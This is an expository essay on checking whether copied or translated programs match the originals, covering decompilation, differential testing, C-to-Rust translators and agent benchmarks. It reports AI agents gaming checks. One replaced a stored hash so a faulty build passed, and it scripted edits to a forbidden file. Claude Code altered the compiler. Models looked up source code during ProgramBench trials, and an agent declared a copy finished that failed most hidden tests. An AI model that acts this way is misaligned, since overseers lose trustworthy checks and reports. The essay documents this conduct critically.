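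New programs can expose differences between an emulator and the real console that existing games do not. near.sh's *State of Emulation I* (2014), which describes emulators as they were around 2004, gives examples from fans who translated Japanese games and tested their work only on emulators. The English version of Ys IV writes its text to video memory while the console is drawing. A real Super Nintendo does not allow this, so no text appears. The emulators did allow it, and this error in them had gone unnoticed because commercial developers tested on real consoles and avoided such writes. Running a new game on these emulators was therefore a poor test of whether it would work on a console, even though they ran nearly every commercial game.

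### Rebuilding a game from its bytes

A compiler discards the names and comments in source code and rearranges much of the rest. In matching decompilation, people try to reconstruct source code that compiles to the same machine code. They work on one function (a self-contained piece of the program) at a time, writing C code, compiling it and revising it until the resulting instructions match the original exactly. Hobbyists have completed matching decompilations of Super Mario 64 and The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, according to gambiconf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?*.

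Byte-for-byte decompilation projects first have to find the right compiler, since another one would turn the same source into different instructions. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes the search for Klonoa: Empire of Dreams, a Game Boy Advance game from July 2001. Two popular compilers came out after the game, which ruled them out. A third, agbcc, reproduced some simple functions exactly from ordinary C code, so the project kept it.

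A difference of one instruction can reveal a bug that ordinary tests would miss. *Echo* (Bi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-processing function recovered by a model, whose version loaded each character as a signed number instead of an unsigned one. The two versions agree on every value from 0 to 127, which includes all unaccented English letters, but a character with the value 200 becomes −56 in the model's version. Testing the function on English text would have shown no difference, but the compiled code differed at the instruction that loads the character.

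A matching project has to keep the original game's bugs, because correcting one would change the bytes. pret, a group that reconstructs Pokémon games, lists them separately. Its *Bugs and Glitches* for Pokémon Platinum covers code that "clearly does not work as intended" and code that works only in limited circumstances. One entry, nicknamed Acid Rain, describes how several kinds of weather can affect a battle at once. pret writes the fixes as lines to delete and lines to add, so anyone who prefers a corrected game can apply them, though the result will no longer match the original.

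The group's pokecrystal project does the same for Pokémon Crystal, in assembly language, a readable form of machine code. Its bug list includes a routine called ClearWRAM that clears only one bank of the console's working memory, as Bulbapedia notes. pret's *Design Flaws* separately lists code that works correctly but would be unnecessary if the developers had designed something else better.

### Agents that match functions

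This work suits language-model agents because a compiler and a comparison program can check every attempt. Even so, Lewis wrote in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* (2025) that anyone relying solely on an agent would not get far. Lewis was decompiling Snowboard Kids 2 and used agents mainly as research assistants.

By December 2025 Lewis had switched to a method in which a script picks the function that looks simplest and hands it to the coding agent Claude Code, with nobody supervising (Willison, 2025). Lewis explains in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* that the agent was told to give up if it had made no progress after more than ten attempts. The share of matched code rose from about 25 to 58 percent.

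It then climbed more slowly to about 75 percent, with 124 functions left, Lewis reports in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*. Claude more or less stopped trying at once on functions of over 1,000 instructions, and it also had trouble with graphics code and mathematics. One remaining function has only 86 instructions, and Lewis knows it calculates an inverse square root, but neither Lewis nor Claude had matched it after months of trying.

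Lewis chose functions as the project went along, so these percentages don't measure how well a model does on a fixed task. For a more controlled test, gambiconf picked 60 functions of varying difficulty from two partly decompiled games, Sonic Advance 3 and Animal Forest, and ran the same process on each three times. Each run started with conventional tools, then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 up to 12 attempts. On average, the process matched 74 percent of the functions. It matched 41 in all three runs, 7 in one or two runs, and 12 in none. A few of the successes in Animal Forest came from the conventional tools alone.

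In mid-2026 a newer model, Claude Fable 5, matched 5 of the 12 functions that Sonnet had always failed to match, according to gambiconf's *Fable 5*. It made each match within three attempts, but its matches cost 3.5 to 4.6 times as much as comparable ones by Sonnet. With Claude Code doing most of the work, gambiconf and two other contributors have also matched 51 percent of Klonoa's code, starting from only the contents of the cartridge.

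Results on other software can be much worse. Bi and colleagues asked models to match 62 functions from the Mirai malware without telling them the original compiler settings. GPT-5.6 matched 5 with one attempt each and 8 with up to 20. The same model working as an agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, matched only 3, although it could compile its code and measure the remaining differences. Bi and colleagues suggest that handling many functions in one session left it less reasoning for each. Their own system, Echo, matched 22. It combines a small model trained for decompilation with a search over compiler settings, and uses the differences that remain after each attempt to guide the next. The game projects did better partly because they had advantages such as a known compiler and similar functions that people had already matched.

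Agents have also tried to pass the check without doing the work. Lewis's project stored a hash, a short code calculated from the original game, and compared it with the hash of each new build. When Claude could not match one function, it replaced the stored hash so that the faulty build would pass. Lewis had to undo everything that came after. Lewis then blocked some actions, including changes to the hash, but has seen Claude write a Python script to edit a file it had been told not to edit.

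While decompiling Klonoa, Claude Code altered the compiler. gambiconf at first accepted the explanation that such an early game might have used an unknown compiler version, but people with more decompilation experience rejected it. Claude also relied heavily on annotations that dictate where the processor keeps each value, claiming that ordinary C could not reproduce the original. C allows assembly instructions in the source, so an agent could match a function by copying its assembly without working out what it does. An identical binary is strong evidence about behavior only if the agent cannot change the compiler or the original. It is little evidence of the source code's quality.

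### All inputs or only some

In the notation used earlier, an output test shows that C(x) = R(x) for every input x in the test set T. If the two binaries are identical, the equation holds for every input, because the same machine runs the same instructions. Nobody has to choose the inputs or even know what the program can do. While exploring Klonoa in an emulator, Claude Code found a minigame hidden for 25 years. To reach it, a player has to hold five buttons while starting the console, then hold Up on the screen for deleting saved games and press Select. Someone rewriting Klonoa from its visible behavior would almost certainly have left the minigame out, and a tester comparing the two games would not have noticed it was missing.

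Output tests can also miss effects of the inputs they cover. *DecompileBench* (2025) criticizes earlier evaluations of decompilers for comparing only inputs and outputs, which ignores error handling and changes to shared data and memory. If the instructions are the same, the error handling and these changes are also the same.

A byte comparison also rejects many good copies. A function that does exactly what the original does will fail if the compiler stores two of its values in different places than it did for the original. On standard benchmarks, Echo produced 2.43 times as many exact matches as GPT-5.6, but only 1.2 times as many functions that passed the benchmarks' output tests. GPT-5.6 had therefore written many functions that passed the tests without matching. Some may be equivalent to the originals and others may fail on untested inputs, but the test results cannot distinguish them.

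The guarantee also covers only the compiled program on the original platform. In Echo's case, it covers single functions and ignores differences in memory addresses. If a programmer compiles the matched source with another compiler, any undefined behavior in it may produce a different result. Moving it to another machine removes any behavior that came from the old hardware. A perfect reconstruction of Speedy Gonzales would still finish level 6-1 on a Super Nintendo, but a PC version built from the same source could hang at the switch because a PC lacks the console's wiring.

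Emulator developers cannot use a byte comparison, because they are writing a program to imitate a machine. A byte comparison also doesn't work for a team moving an old program from COBOL to Java, or for an agent that has to rewrite a program in a language of its choice without seeing the original code. They all have to run both the original and the replacement and compare the outputs.

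## Differential testing: what comparing two programs can and cannot show

Differential testing means running two programs on the same inputs and examining every difference in their outputs. The name comes from McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), which describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL tested C compilers. Its main advantage is that the tester does not need to know the right answers. A computer can easily check whether two compilers make a million randomly generated programs print the same thing, though nobody could work out by hand what those programs should print.

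McKeeman thought developers could use differential testing to look for bugs in their own program by comparing it with competing ones, or to check that a new program behaved like the one it was replacing. The procedure is much the same for both uses until a difference appears and someone has to decide what it means.

### From random input to bug report

A compiler's input is source code, so DIGITAL's engineers wrote a generator that produced C programs at random. Its output had seven levels of quality. Level 1 was a string of random characters, which rarely got past a compiler's first stage. At level 7, the generator started from a partly written program, filled in the rest according to the rules of C, and made it print its variables at the end. Even the lower levels exposed bugs. One compiler crashed on 1E1000, a 1 followed by a thousand zeros.

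The engineers compiled each program with DIGITAL's compiler and several others, ran the compiled versions and compared their output. The programs printed only a few digits of each floating-point number because the engineers were not interested in rounding errors. Every tester has to decide how strict to make the comparison, since a very strict one reports many trivial differences and a loose one misses important ones.

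Some differences are not bugs. For example, C does not define the result of shifting a 32-bit number by 40 places, so the same program may give different outputs when built with two correct compilers. When outputs differed, the engineers' software regenerated the program with a check around each arithmetic operation and discarded the test if a check failed.

A typical test program was 500 to 600 lines long, so another program shortened it to make the bug easier to find. It tried changes such as deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and kept each change only if the problem was still there. This could take 10,000 compilations or more, but it usually left only a few lines.

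A person then had to read those lines and decide which compiler was wrong. Most of the bugs were in the compilers DIGITAL used for comparison. DIGITAL's own developers did not always welcome reports of the rest, and "Nobody would do that" was a typical reply.

### Hundreds of bugs in C compilers

DIGITAL's software checked for only a few kinds of undefined behavior. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds, plus 52 kinds of unspecified behavior, where a compiler may choose among several results. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a generator whose programs avoid all of these or do not depend on them, so each program has only one correct output on a given type of machine. The output is a checksum, a single number calculated from the program's variables when it finishes. If two compilers produce the same checksum and a third produces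 a different one, the third probably has a bug.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. GCC's developers considered 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to delay a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. For example, the version of GCC that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a short function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

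GCC and LLVM already had large test suites. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's suite, the share of GCC's code that the tests ran rose only from 75.1 to 75.6 percent. This suggests that many of the bugs Csmith found were in code that the existing tests ran, but with inputs that did not expose them.

### Errors that both programs share

If two programs make the same mistake, their outputs agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. A faithful copy shares its reference program's mistakes by design, but programmers working independently can also make the same ones. This mattered in the 1980s, when some engineers proposed having two teams write separate versions of a safety-critical program, running both on large numbers of tests, and assuming that the output was right whenever the two agreed.

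Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, they ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

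Even independent programs will sometimes fail on the same test by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the probability that none fails is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

The probability P₁ that exactly one program fails is the sum, over all the programs, of P₀ × pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). The probability that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

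Some pairs were much more alike than this total suggests. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 tests, and program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about 0.3 tests, but program 20 failed all 323 tests that program 8 failed.

Knight and Leveson counted programs that failed on the same test, whether or not they gave the same wrong output. Each program produced 241 values per test, so comparing two failing programs could still have exposed some of these errors. But some students made the same mistakes. Four of them compared angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot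 that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused either mistake.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Each of 23 models tried to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. Of these 48 programs, 27 made no errors on a million more tests. The others often failed on the same tests. There were 429 tests on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

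The agents' most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 5 centered on (5, 0), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit in a circle of radius 6. Different agents made this mistake in all three languages, so comparing a Pascal program with a Rust one would often not have exposed it.

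Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same tendency on 224 programming-contest problems. They used 12 models, many of them small or fairly old. In about 66 percent of pairs, the two programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the figure was 72 percent.

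Compilers may be an exception. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most of the bugs were in the parts of a compiler that rearrange code, and different compilers represent that code very differently internally. But the students and agents all had to solve the same geometry problems, so an agent that has never seen a reference program's code could still reproduce one of its bugs by finding the same part of the problem difficult.

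### Deciding which program is wrong

When two programs disagree on a valid input that has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the outputs do not show which. With a third program, the tester can take the majority answer. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three from their 48 programs. A single program failed 387 times per million tests on average, while the majority of a group failed 131 times. But the majority is wrong when two programs in the group share a mistake, and some groups still failed 419 times per million tests.

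A team replacing an old program usually has only the old program and the new one, so it cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote. In exact matching, the tester decides in advance that the copy is wrong wherever the two differ. McKeeman described this for a company that is retiring an old compiler and does not want to upset its customers. The comparison flags every new result that differs from the old one, "correct or not".

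McKeeman also suggested saving a program's current outputs as the expected results of future tests. Programmers now call these characterization tests. If a saved output is wrong, the program is no worse than before, and if a later version gives a different output, developers know that one of the two versions is wrong. But when a programmer fixes a bug, the program will fail the test that recorded it, and somebody has to notice that the test is wrong.

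### The chance of finding a rare quirk

Suppose that a program has a quirk that a copy does not reproduce, and that each random test triggers it with probability p. One test misses the quirk with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of finding it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, has a median of 770 tests per program. If a quirk is triggered by one input in a thousand, 770 random tests have about a 54 percent chance of finding it, but if it is triggered by one in a million, the chance is less than 0.1 percent.

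| Share of inputs that trigger the quirk | Chance that 770 tests find it | Tests needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.96 percent | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 54 percent | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 percent | about 3 million |

Quirks that are individually rare can be common as a group. A program with a thousand separate quirks, each triggered by a different one-millionth of its inputs, has a 54 percent chance of showing at least one of them in 770 tests. Even when one appears, the tests will usually miss at least 998 of the thousand. A copy that passes all 770 tests may also differ from the original fairly often. A copy that differs on 0.39 percent of inputs has a 5 percent chance of passing.

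Real bugs can cause failures this rarely. One student in Knight and Leveson's experiment typed y[i] instead of y[j], so the program used the wrong point's coordinate. The error caused only 1,297 failures in a million tests, though it looks serious. By the formula, such a program had a 77 percent chance of passing the 200 tests required for admission. GCC 4.5.0 miscompiled about 54 in every million Csmith programs, so testing it on 770 of them would have had about a 4 percent chance of revealing an error.

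The value of p depends on how the tester chooses inputs. A tester who suspects that a program mishandles empty files can try one directly, but a generator that never produces an empty file will never find the problem. The formula is only a rough guide for handwritten test suites, because they are not random samples. They tend to find only the quirks that somebody thought of.

A proof can cover every input without running the program on any of them. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, have proved that most of its steps preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found a few bugs in parts of it that the proof did not cover. They then spent six years of processor time testing the version under development in 2011 and found no program that it miscompiled.

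AI may make it more common to prove that a translated program behaves like the original. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) describes R2C2, a tool that attempts such proofs. On 519 translations of C programs into Rust, it proved 486 correct, found a counterexample for 26 and failed on the other 7. The C programs were short, and proving this about a whole application would be much harder.

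### Re-testing C-to-Rust translators

Rust is a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C. Several research groups have built systems that use language models to translate C into Rust, and each group reports a success rate based on its own check. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveys 34 of these systems. In 25 of them, the model revises its translation after seeing test results. Only six of those 25 have reported results on held-out tests, which the system never used while revising. Only one of the 34, Heimdall, had its check tested on translations known to be wrong.

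Eleven of the groups had published both the original C and their Rust in a form others could run. Hassnain re-tested all eleven by running both programs on newly generated inputs and comparing every output, including error codes and any files written. Hassnain counted differences with the same cause in the Rust code as one defect.

All eleven systems had released defective translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations. Of these defects, 93 were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. Of the defective translations, 86 had passed the systems' own checks. In 81 of these cases, the check never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the defect. In three more, the check used such an input but compared only part of the output.

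The following translations all passed the checks of the systems that produced them.

| System and program | Defect in the Rust | Why the check missed it |
|---|---|---|
| VERT, hexagonal numbers | Returns 9 instead of 15 for n = 3 | The check never compared the two results |
| His2Trans, text buffer | When told to append one letter of "hello", appends the whole word | No test called the function |
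| C2SaferRust, the `head` command | Loses the last 4,095 bytes of a file | The test sent the output to a dummy device that accepts no data |
| SACTOR, poker odds | A function returns "true" for every card | The test printed a failure but reported success to the system, which looked no further |
| RustMap, bzip2 compression | Begins every compressed file with 5,000 zero bytes | The check ran a recovery tool on the file before decompressing it |

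VERT's mistake would have been easy to find. The nth hexagonal number is n(2n − 1), but the Rust program calculates n². VERT used a model checker, a tool that can prove a statement for a limited range of inputs. As released, the tool ran the Rust program on 12, was set up to run the C program only on 0 or 1, and never reached the line that compares the results. Hassnain found that this line was unreachable in all 90 passes VERT recorded for this tool. The two programs give the same results for 0 and 1, so comparing them on those inputs would not have revealed the mistake either. They first differ at n = 2, where the C returns 6 and the Rust returns 4.

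Other failures came from the choice of inputs. Syzygy's paper reports that its translation of a compression program passed a million random tests. Every input was at least 10 characters long. Hassnain found that the translation produces nothing for an empty file, while the C program produces a short but valid output. Another system, ACTOR, was graded on hidden tests, and 26 of the translations that passed were defective. Fourteen of these differed from the C only in how they read numbers. For example, C's usual functions for reading a number accept a space in front of it, but the Rust function the model used does not.

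Checks generally caught a defect when they compared complete outputs on an input that exposed it. The system FLOURINE tests its translations on random inputs, and its log shows that it correctly rejected all six of the defective files that Hassnain found. Its developers still published those files among the successes, apparently because they released the first attempt instead of the one that passed.

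Success rates can also mislead because of how people count. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (Dehghan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 87 percent functional equivalence for its system, Rustine, after a developer repaired some of the translations. This is the share of individual checks passed across 23 programs, but two of the programs contain almost 99 percent of the checks. Rustine's translation of bzip2 passed all 36 of its checks, but those tests run only 6 percent of the lines in the original C program.

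### Leaving out undefined behavior

Hassnain did not count a difference if the C program had undefined behavior on that input, because any result from the Rust program is then consistent with the C. To check for this, Hassnain compiled the C program with GCC and Clang (LLVM's C compiler) and added sanitizers, which report invalid memory access and many other undefined operations while a program runs. The C program also had to give the same output at three compiler optimization levels, and with characters treated as either signed or unsigned numbers. A difference counted only if the C program passed all these tests on the input that caused it.

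The tests can flag differences that are not defects. One C program read old data left in memory, which the sanitizers did not detect, so Hassnain excluded that case by hand. Hassnain also excluded inputs that the original program's documentation rules out, and a few other cases in which C does not specify the result. These exclusions removed 15 of 180 possible defects. Four more were programs that hung or would not build, and Hassnain could not confirm a cause for one other.

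Hassnain's standard is more lenient than exact matching. A copy of the overflowing C program described earlier would have to return −147,483,648 to match exactly, while Hassnain would accept any result. R2C2 is stricter than Hassnain because it compares the programs after a compiler has partly translated them. By then, the compiler may have assigned one result to an operation that C leaves undefined. R2C2 reported 23 false positives for this reason.

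### Planting bugs to test the tests

A tester who finds no differences may have a good translation or a poor set of tests. To tell these apart, Hassnain used mutation analysis, which involves planting bugs one at a time, in translations that had agreed with the C code. A planted bug might replace a plus sign with a minus sign or change a constant by one. The share of planted bugs that the tests catch measures how good the tests are.

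Hassnain's tests caught 91 percent of the bugs planted in PtrTrans's translation, 88 percent in FLOURINE's simpler functions, at least 42 percent in ACTOR's programs and only 20 percent in C2SaferRust's. Many of the bugs missed in C2SaferRust's programs were in code that the tests never ran. The translations probably contain more defects than the 160 that Hassnain found, but the catch rates cannot be used to estimate how many, because a model's mistakes may be easier or harder to find than planted bugs such as a changed plus sign.

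Hassnain used an AI assistant to sort the differences into defects. To check its work, an author classified 12 cases without seeing the assistant's answers. The two agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample, but disagreed in two cases about what to count. The total of 160 therefore depends partly on judgment, although Hassnain confirmed the cause of every counted defect in the Rust code.

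### Defects in which the Rust may be right

In 12 of the 160 defects, the Rust differs from the C because it includes a bug fix or matches a recorded expected output. One is in the text buffer library that His2Trans translated, where the supplied C version has a bug and the Rust gives the correct result. Hassnain counted this as a defect because the C was the oracle. It would be a silent correction, in which a copy does what was probably intended, unlike the reference program, but doesn't report the change.

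Other cases came from AdaTrans, a system that translates solutions to programming puzzles. While revising a translation, AdaTrans compares its outputs with the puzzle's expected answers. Hassnain tested translations for 100 puzzles and found that the original C programs for seven of them did not produce the expected answers. Three of AdaTrans's nine defective translations gave the expected answers instead of the C program's outputs. No translation of these programs could have satisfied both AdaTrans's examples and Hassnain's comparison, because the two required different outputs for the same input.

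## How agents are trained and graded on matching a program

AdaTrans could check its translations against published answers to programming puzzles, but most software has no such answers. Someone who wants to train or test an agent on copying a program can instead treat the program's own outputs as correct, including any that result from bugs.

### Replication training

Barnett and colleagues published their proposal for replication training in June 2025 through their company, Mechanize, which builds training tasks for AI models. They argued that reinforcement learning was using too few tasks. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained its R1 model on about 600,000 math problems, which would take a person about six years of nonstop work at five minutes each. To use as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, a developer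 would need tasks worth roughly 10,000 years of human work, about as much as went into Windows Server 2008. People can't write that many tasks by hand, but existing programs could supply them.

Barnett and colleagues suggested starting with command-line tools, which people run by typing a command and which usually output text. The first targets would be tools for obscure hashing and encryption algorithms, followed by websites, professional software and games. Bugs are likely to be a bigger problem in the later targets. An encryption algorithm usually has an exact definition, so a tester can check a tool's output against it. But nobody has written down most of what a game is meant to do, so a recording of its behavior includes any mistakes it shipped with.

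The proposal was meant to teach models to follow long instructions precisely, notice their own errors and keep working for the equivalent of months. Barnett and colleagues doubted this would be enough to automate all work, because a skilled programmer is not necessarily a good manager. They did not discuss what a model might learn from copying bugs.

They were predicting what AI laboratories would do, and part of the prediction now looks practical. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) describe a largely automatic way to turn open-source programs into copying tasks, which they note could produce training data as well as a benchmark. (John Yang, the first author, is not the Yang who tested C compilers.) This is not evidence that a laboratory has trained a model on such tasks, but public benchmarks do show in detail how the grading would work.

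### How ProgramBench records its tests

ProgramBench, released in May 2026, tests whether agents can rebuild 200 command-line programs. The smallest has 212 lines of code and the median has 8,635. The largest include FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and the interpreter for the PHP programming language.

Yang and colleagues had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 do most of the work of building the benchmark. For each program, the agent first compiled the source code into the reference program. It then wrote tests, for which it could read the source code, the documentation and any existing tests, and it ran the program on many inputs to see what happened. Each test requires a copy to do the same thing as the reference program on the same input, such as print certain text, write a certain file or return the same exit code, a number that signals success or failure. The agent kept measuring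 line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests ran, and added tests to reach the remaining lines.

The agent then had to revise any test that the reference program failed or that a checking program flagged as weak, such as one that checked only whether the program finished without an error. Finally, Yang and colleagues discarded any test that the reference program did not pass every time, along with any that a dummy program could pass. That left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. The agent wrote about 80 percent of them and took the rest from the projects' own test suites.

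An agent taking the benchmark gets the reference program, its documentation and some sample files, such as images. It can run the program any number of times and write the copy in any language, but it cannot read the program's machine code or see the tests. It also has no internet access, because when models had it in trials, judges flagged three of four for cheating on 20 to 36 percent of tasks, mostly by looking up the source code.

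On a sample of 100 programs, the recorded tests ran 79.7 percent of the lines on average, compared with 56.8 percent for the developers' own tests. For 12 programs whose developers maintain tests of the whole program, the recorded tests averaged 62 percent and the developers' tests 66 percent. Tests can also run a line without catching a bug in it, as the Csmith results for GCC showed.

Some ProgramBench tests don't require an exact match. One loads a small table into DuckDB, a database program, and queries it for the names of people with a value above 150. The test checks only that the output contains "Bob" and does not contain "Alice", so a copy could format the answer differently and still pass. Another test sends a sound file through FFmpeg and requires every byte to come out unchanged.

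### How a bug becomes the right answer

ProgramBench keeps only tests that the reference program passes, so they all work as characterization tests, whatever they were written to check.

Suppose Excel were one of the 200 programs. An agent that knows 1900 was not a leap year might write a test requiring 1 March 1900 for day 60. Excel would fail this test, so the agent would have to change the required answer to 29 February or lose the test. A test that required 29 February from the start would pass the screening. The screening would also remove a test from a project's own suite if the developers had written it for a bug they had not yet fixed, because the reference program would fail it.

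Running each test several times removes outputs that vary, such as those that depend on the time of day, but not results that depend on how the program happened to be compiled. A compiled program that overflows and returns −147,483,648 will usually return the same number every time, so the tests would record it as correct.

One critic of ProgramBench noticed that 79 of a task's tests, about a tenth, were marked as ignored because the reference program had failed them. The critic took this as a sign that the tests were poor. Ignoring them is fair to the agents, since no faithful copy could pass them. But a test can fail because its author made a mistake or because it found a real bug in the reference program, and the screening doesn't distinguish between the two.

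In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of accidents among the recorded answers. They used ProgramBench's tests for 165 programs to produce written specifications, and 20 of the specifications gave the exact place in the source code where an error occurred. One example is the message "panicked at src/main.rs:24:40", which a Rust program prints when it hits an error it does not handle at line 24, column 40 of that file. A copy written in Python would have no such file but would still have to print the message. Even the original could fail the test if someone added a blank line near the top of the file and recompiled the program.

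Egashira and colleagues replaced these locations with a placeholder and removed tests that checked them. They say that everything they built from the reference programs still has those programs' bugs and "incidental behavior", and that subtler cases may remain.

Their procedure also shows how a bug can move from a test into a specification. An agent wrote each specification by describing what the tests checked. Other agents then used it to write programs and new tests, and another agent sorted the failures. If the specification contradicted the reference program, the agents were instructed to treat the specification as wrong, and one of them corrected it. Egashira and colleagues call the result a specification of "intended behavior", but where intended and actual behavior differ, it describes the actual behavior. An agent that received only this document could not tell which requirements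 began as bugs.

The developers' own documentation matches the programs less closely than the derived specifications do. On 30 programs with extensive documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one set of tests from the documentation and another from the derived specifications. The reference programs passed 75.4 percent of the first set and 86.7 percent of the second. Many of the extra failures occurred because the documentation left out details. Some may have occurred because the program did not do what its documentation described, and someone looking for bugs would want to keep those cases.

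### MirrorCode's visible and hidden tests

MirrorCode is a similar benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, two research organizations that measure what AI systems can do. The first results came out in April (Rein 2026, *MirrorCode*), and the full version followed in June. The benchmark has 25 programs, including gotree, which biologists use to edit evolutionary trees, and pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple.

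As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the reference program but cannot read its code or use the internet. The main difference is that it can also see most of the tests. According to Epoch AI, the tests come from the original projects, real-world data and inputs written with the help of language models. On average, 34 percent of the tests are hidden, so an agent cannot pass by storing the answers to the visible ones. The grader runs the copy without access to the reference program and compares everything the copy prints, including error messages, with what the reference program printed.

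| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests per program | 224 to 14,645, median 770 | Hundreds to thousands |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two-thirds |
| What has to match | Whatever the test checks, such as some text, a file or an exit code | All printed output and error messages |
| Language of the copy | The agent's choice | Assigned |
| Condition for solving a task | Every test passes | Every test passes, including held-out tests |

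Visible tests change how an agent encounters a bug. In MirrorCode, an agent may see a wrong answer listed as the required output in a test file before it has written any code. In ProgramBench, it has to find the bug by running the reference program on an input that triggers it. An agent that writes what the program's author probably intended may never learn that the program behaves differently.

### Scores at launch and since

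None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested at launch passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95 percent of the tests for 3 percent of the programs. Opus 4.6 had the highest average share of tests passed, at 52.0 percent. About a week later, a GPT model became the first to pass every test for a program, according to the host of an interview with John Yang published by Snorkel AI.

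Scores on MirrorCode were much higher at launch. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) quotes MirrorCode's developers as reporting that 17 of the 25 programs were copied perfectly at least once, and that four more had a copy that passed over 99 percent of the tests. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent and copied only simpler programs, such as a calendar. The hardest program was ruff, which checks and formats Python code.

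The two sets of results are not directly comparable. A program counts toward MirrorCode's total if just one of several runs is perfect, and MirrorCode's developers chose programs that they considered fair. Its agents could also check their work against visible tests and had far larger budgets. Copying gotree with Opus 4.7 cost $251 and took 14 hours, while the same model's ProgramBench runs cost an average of $3.81 per program. One of MirrorCode's largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. ProgramBench's time limit rarely stopped its agents, though, and they submitted their copies voluntarily in 98 percent of runs.

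Newer results on ProgramBench are considerably better. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, September 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 passed an average of 58.0 percent of the tests in Codex and 71.5 percent with the paper's own software, which separates deciding what to do next from doing the work. Opus 4.8 improved less, from 65.5 percent in Claude Code to 67.2 percent with the paper's software.

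In October, Egashira and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra passed 92.7 percent of the tests for their 165 programs and Claude Opus 5 passed 91.8 percent. These agents had an easier task because they worked from the detailed specifications, which already described the behavior that the tests checked.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, November 2026) includes a test in which agents copied atlas, a tool for managing the structure of databases. GPT-5.6 Sol declared its copy finished after the copy passed the agent's own checks, but it passed only 47 percent of the hidden tests. The score rose to 75 percent when Lyu and colleagues added an instruction to first try every command, option and input format on the reference program and record the exact outputs. GPT-6.1 Sol, a later model that works longer before stopping, reached 88 percent without the instruction.

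The added instruction in effect asks the agent to write its own characterization tests. Lyu and colleagues also ran some agents for up to 20 hours, repeatedly telling them to compare the two programs and "fix every difference", which treats each difference as a mistake in the copy. ProgramBench's standard prompt likewise asks for "identical behavior". An agent that corrects a bug in the original therefore disobeys its instructions and risks a lower score.

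### What correcting a bug costs

How much an agent loses by correcting a bug depends on how many tests touch the bug and how the grader combines the results. Suppose a program has N tests and a correction changes the result of k of them. If the copy is otherwise perfect, the share of tests it passes is

1 − k/N.

If an otherwise perfect copy corrects a quirk that affects one of 770 tests, its pass rate falls from 100 to 99.87 percent. If the grader gives credit only when every test passes, its score falls from 1 to 0. Yang and colleagues also report how many programs pass at least 95 percent of their tests, a threshold the copy would still meet after correcting 38 such quirks.

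| Quirks corrected, each touched by a different test | Tests passed | Share passed | Credit if 95 percent must pass | Credit if all must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 100 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 769 | 99.87 percent | 1 | 0 |
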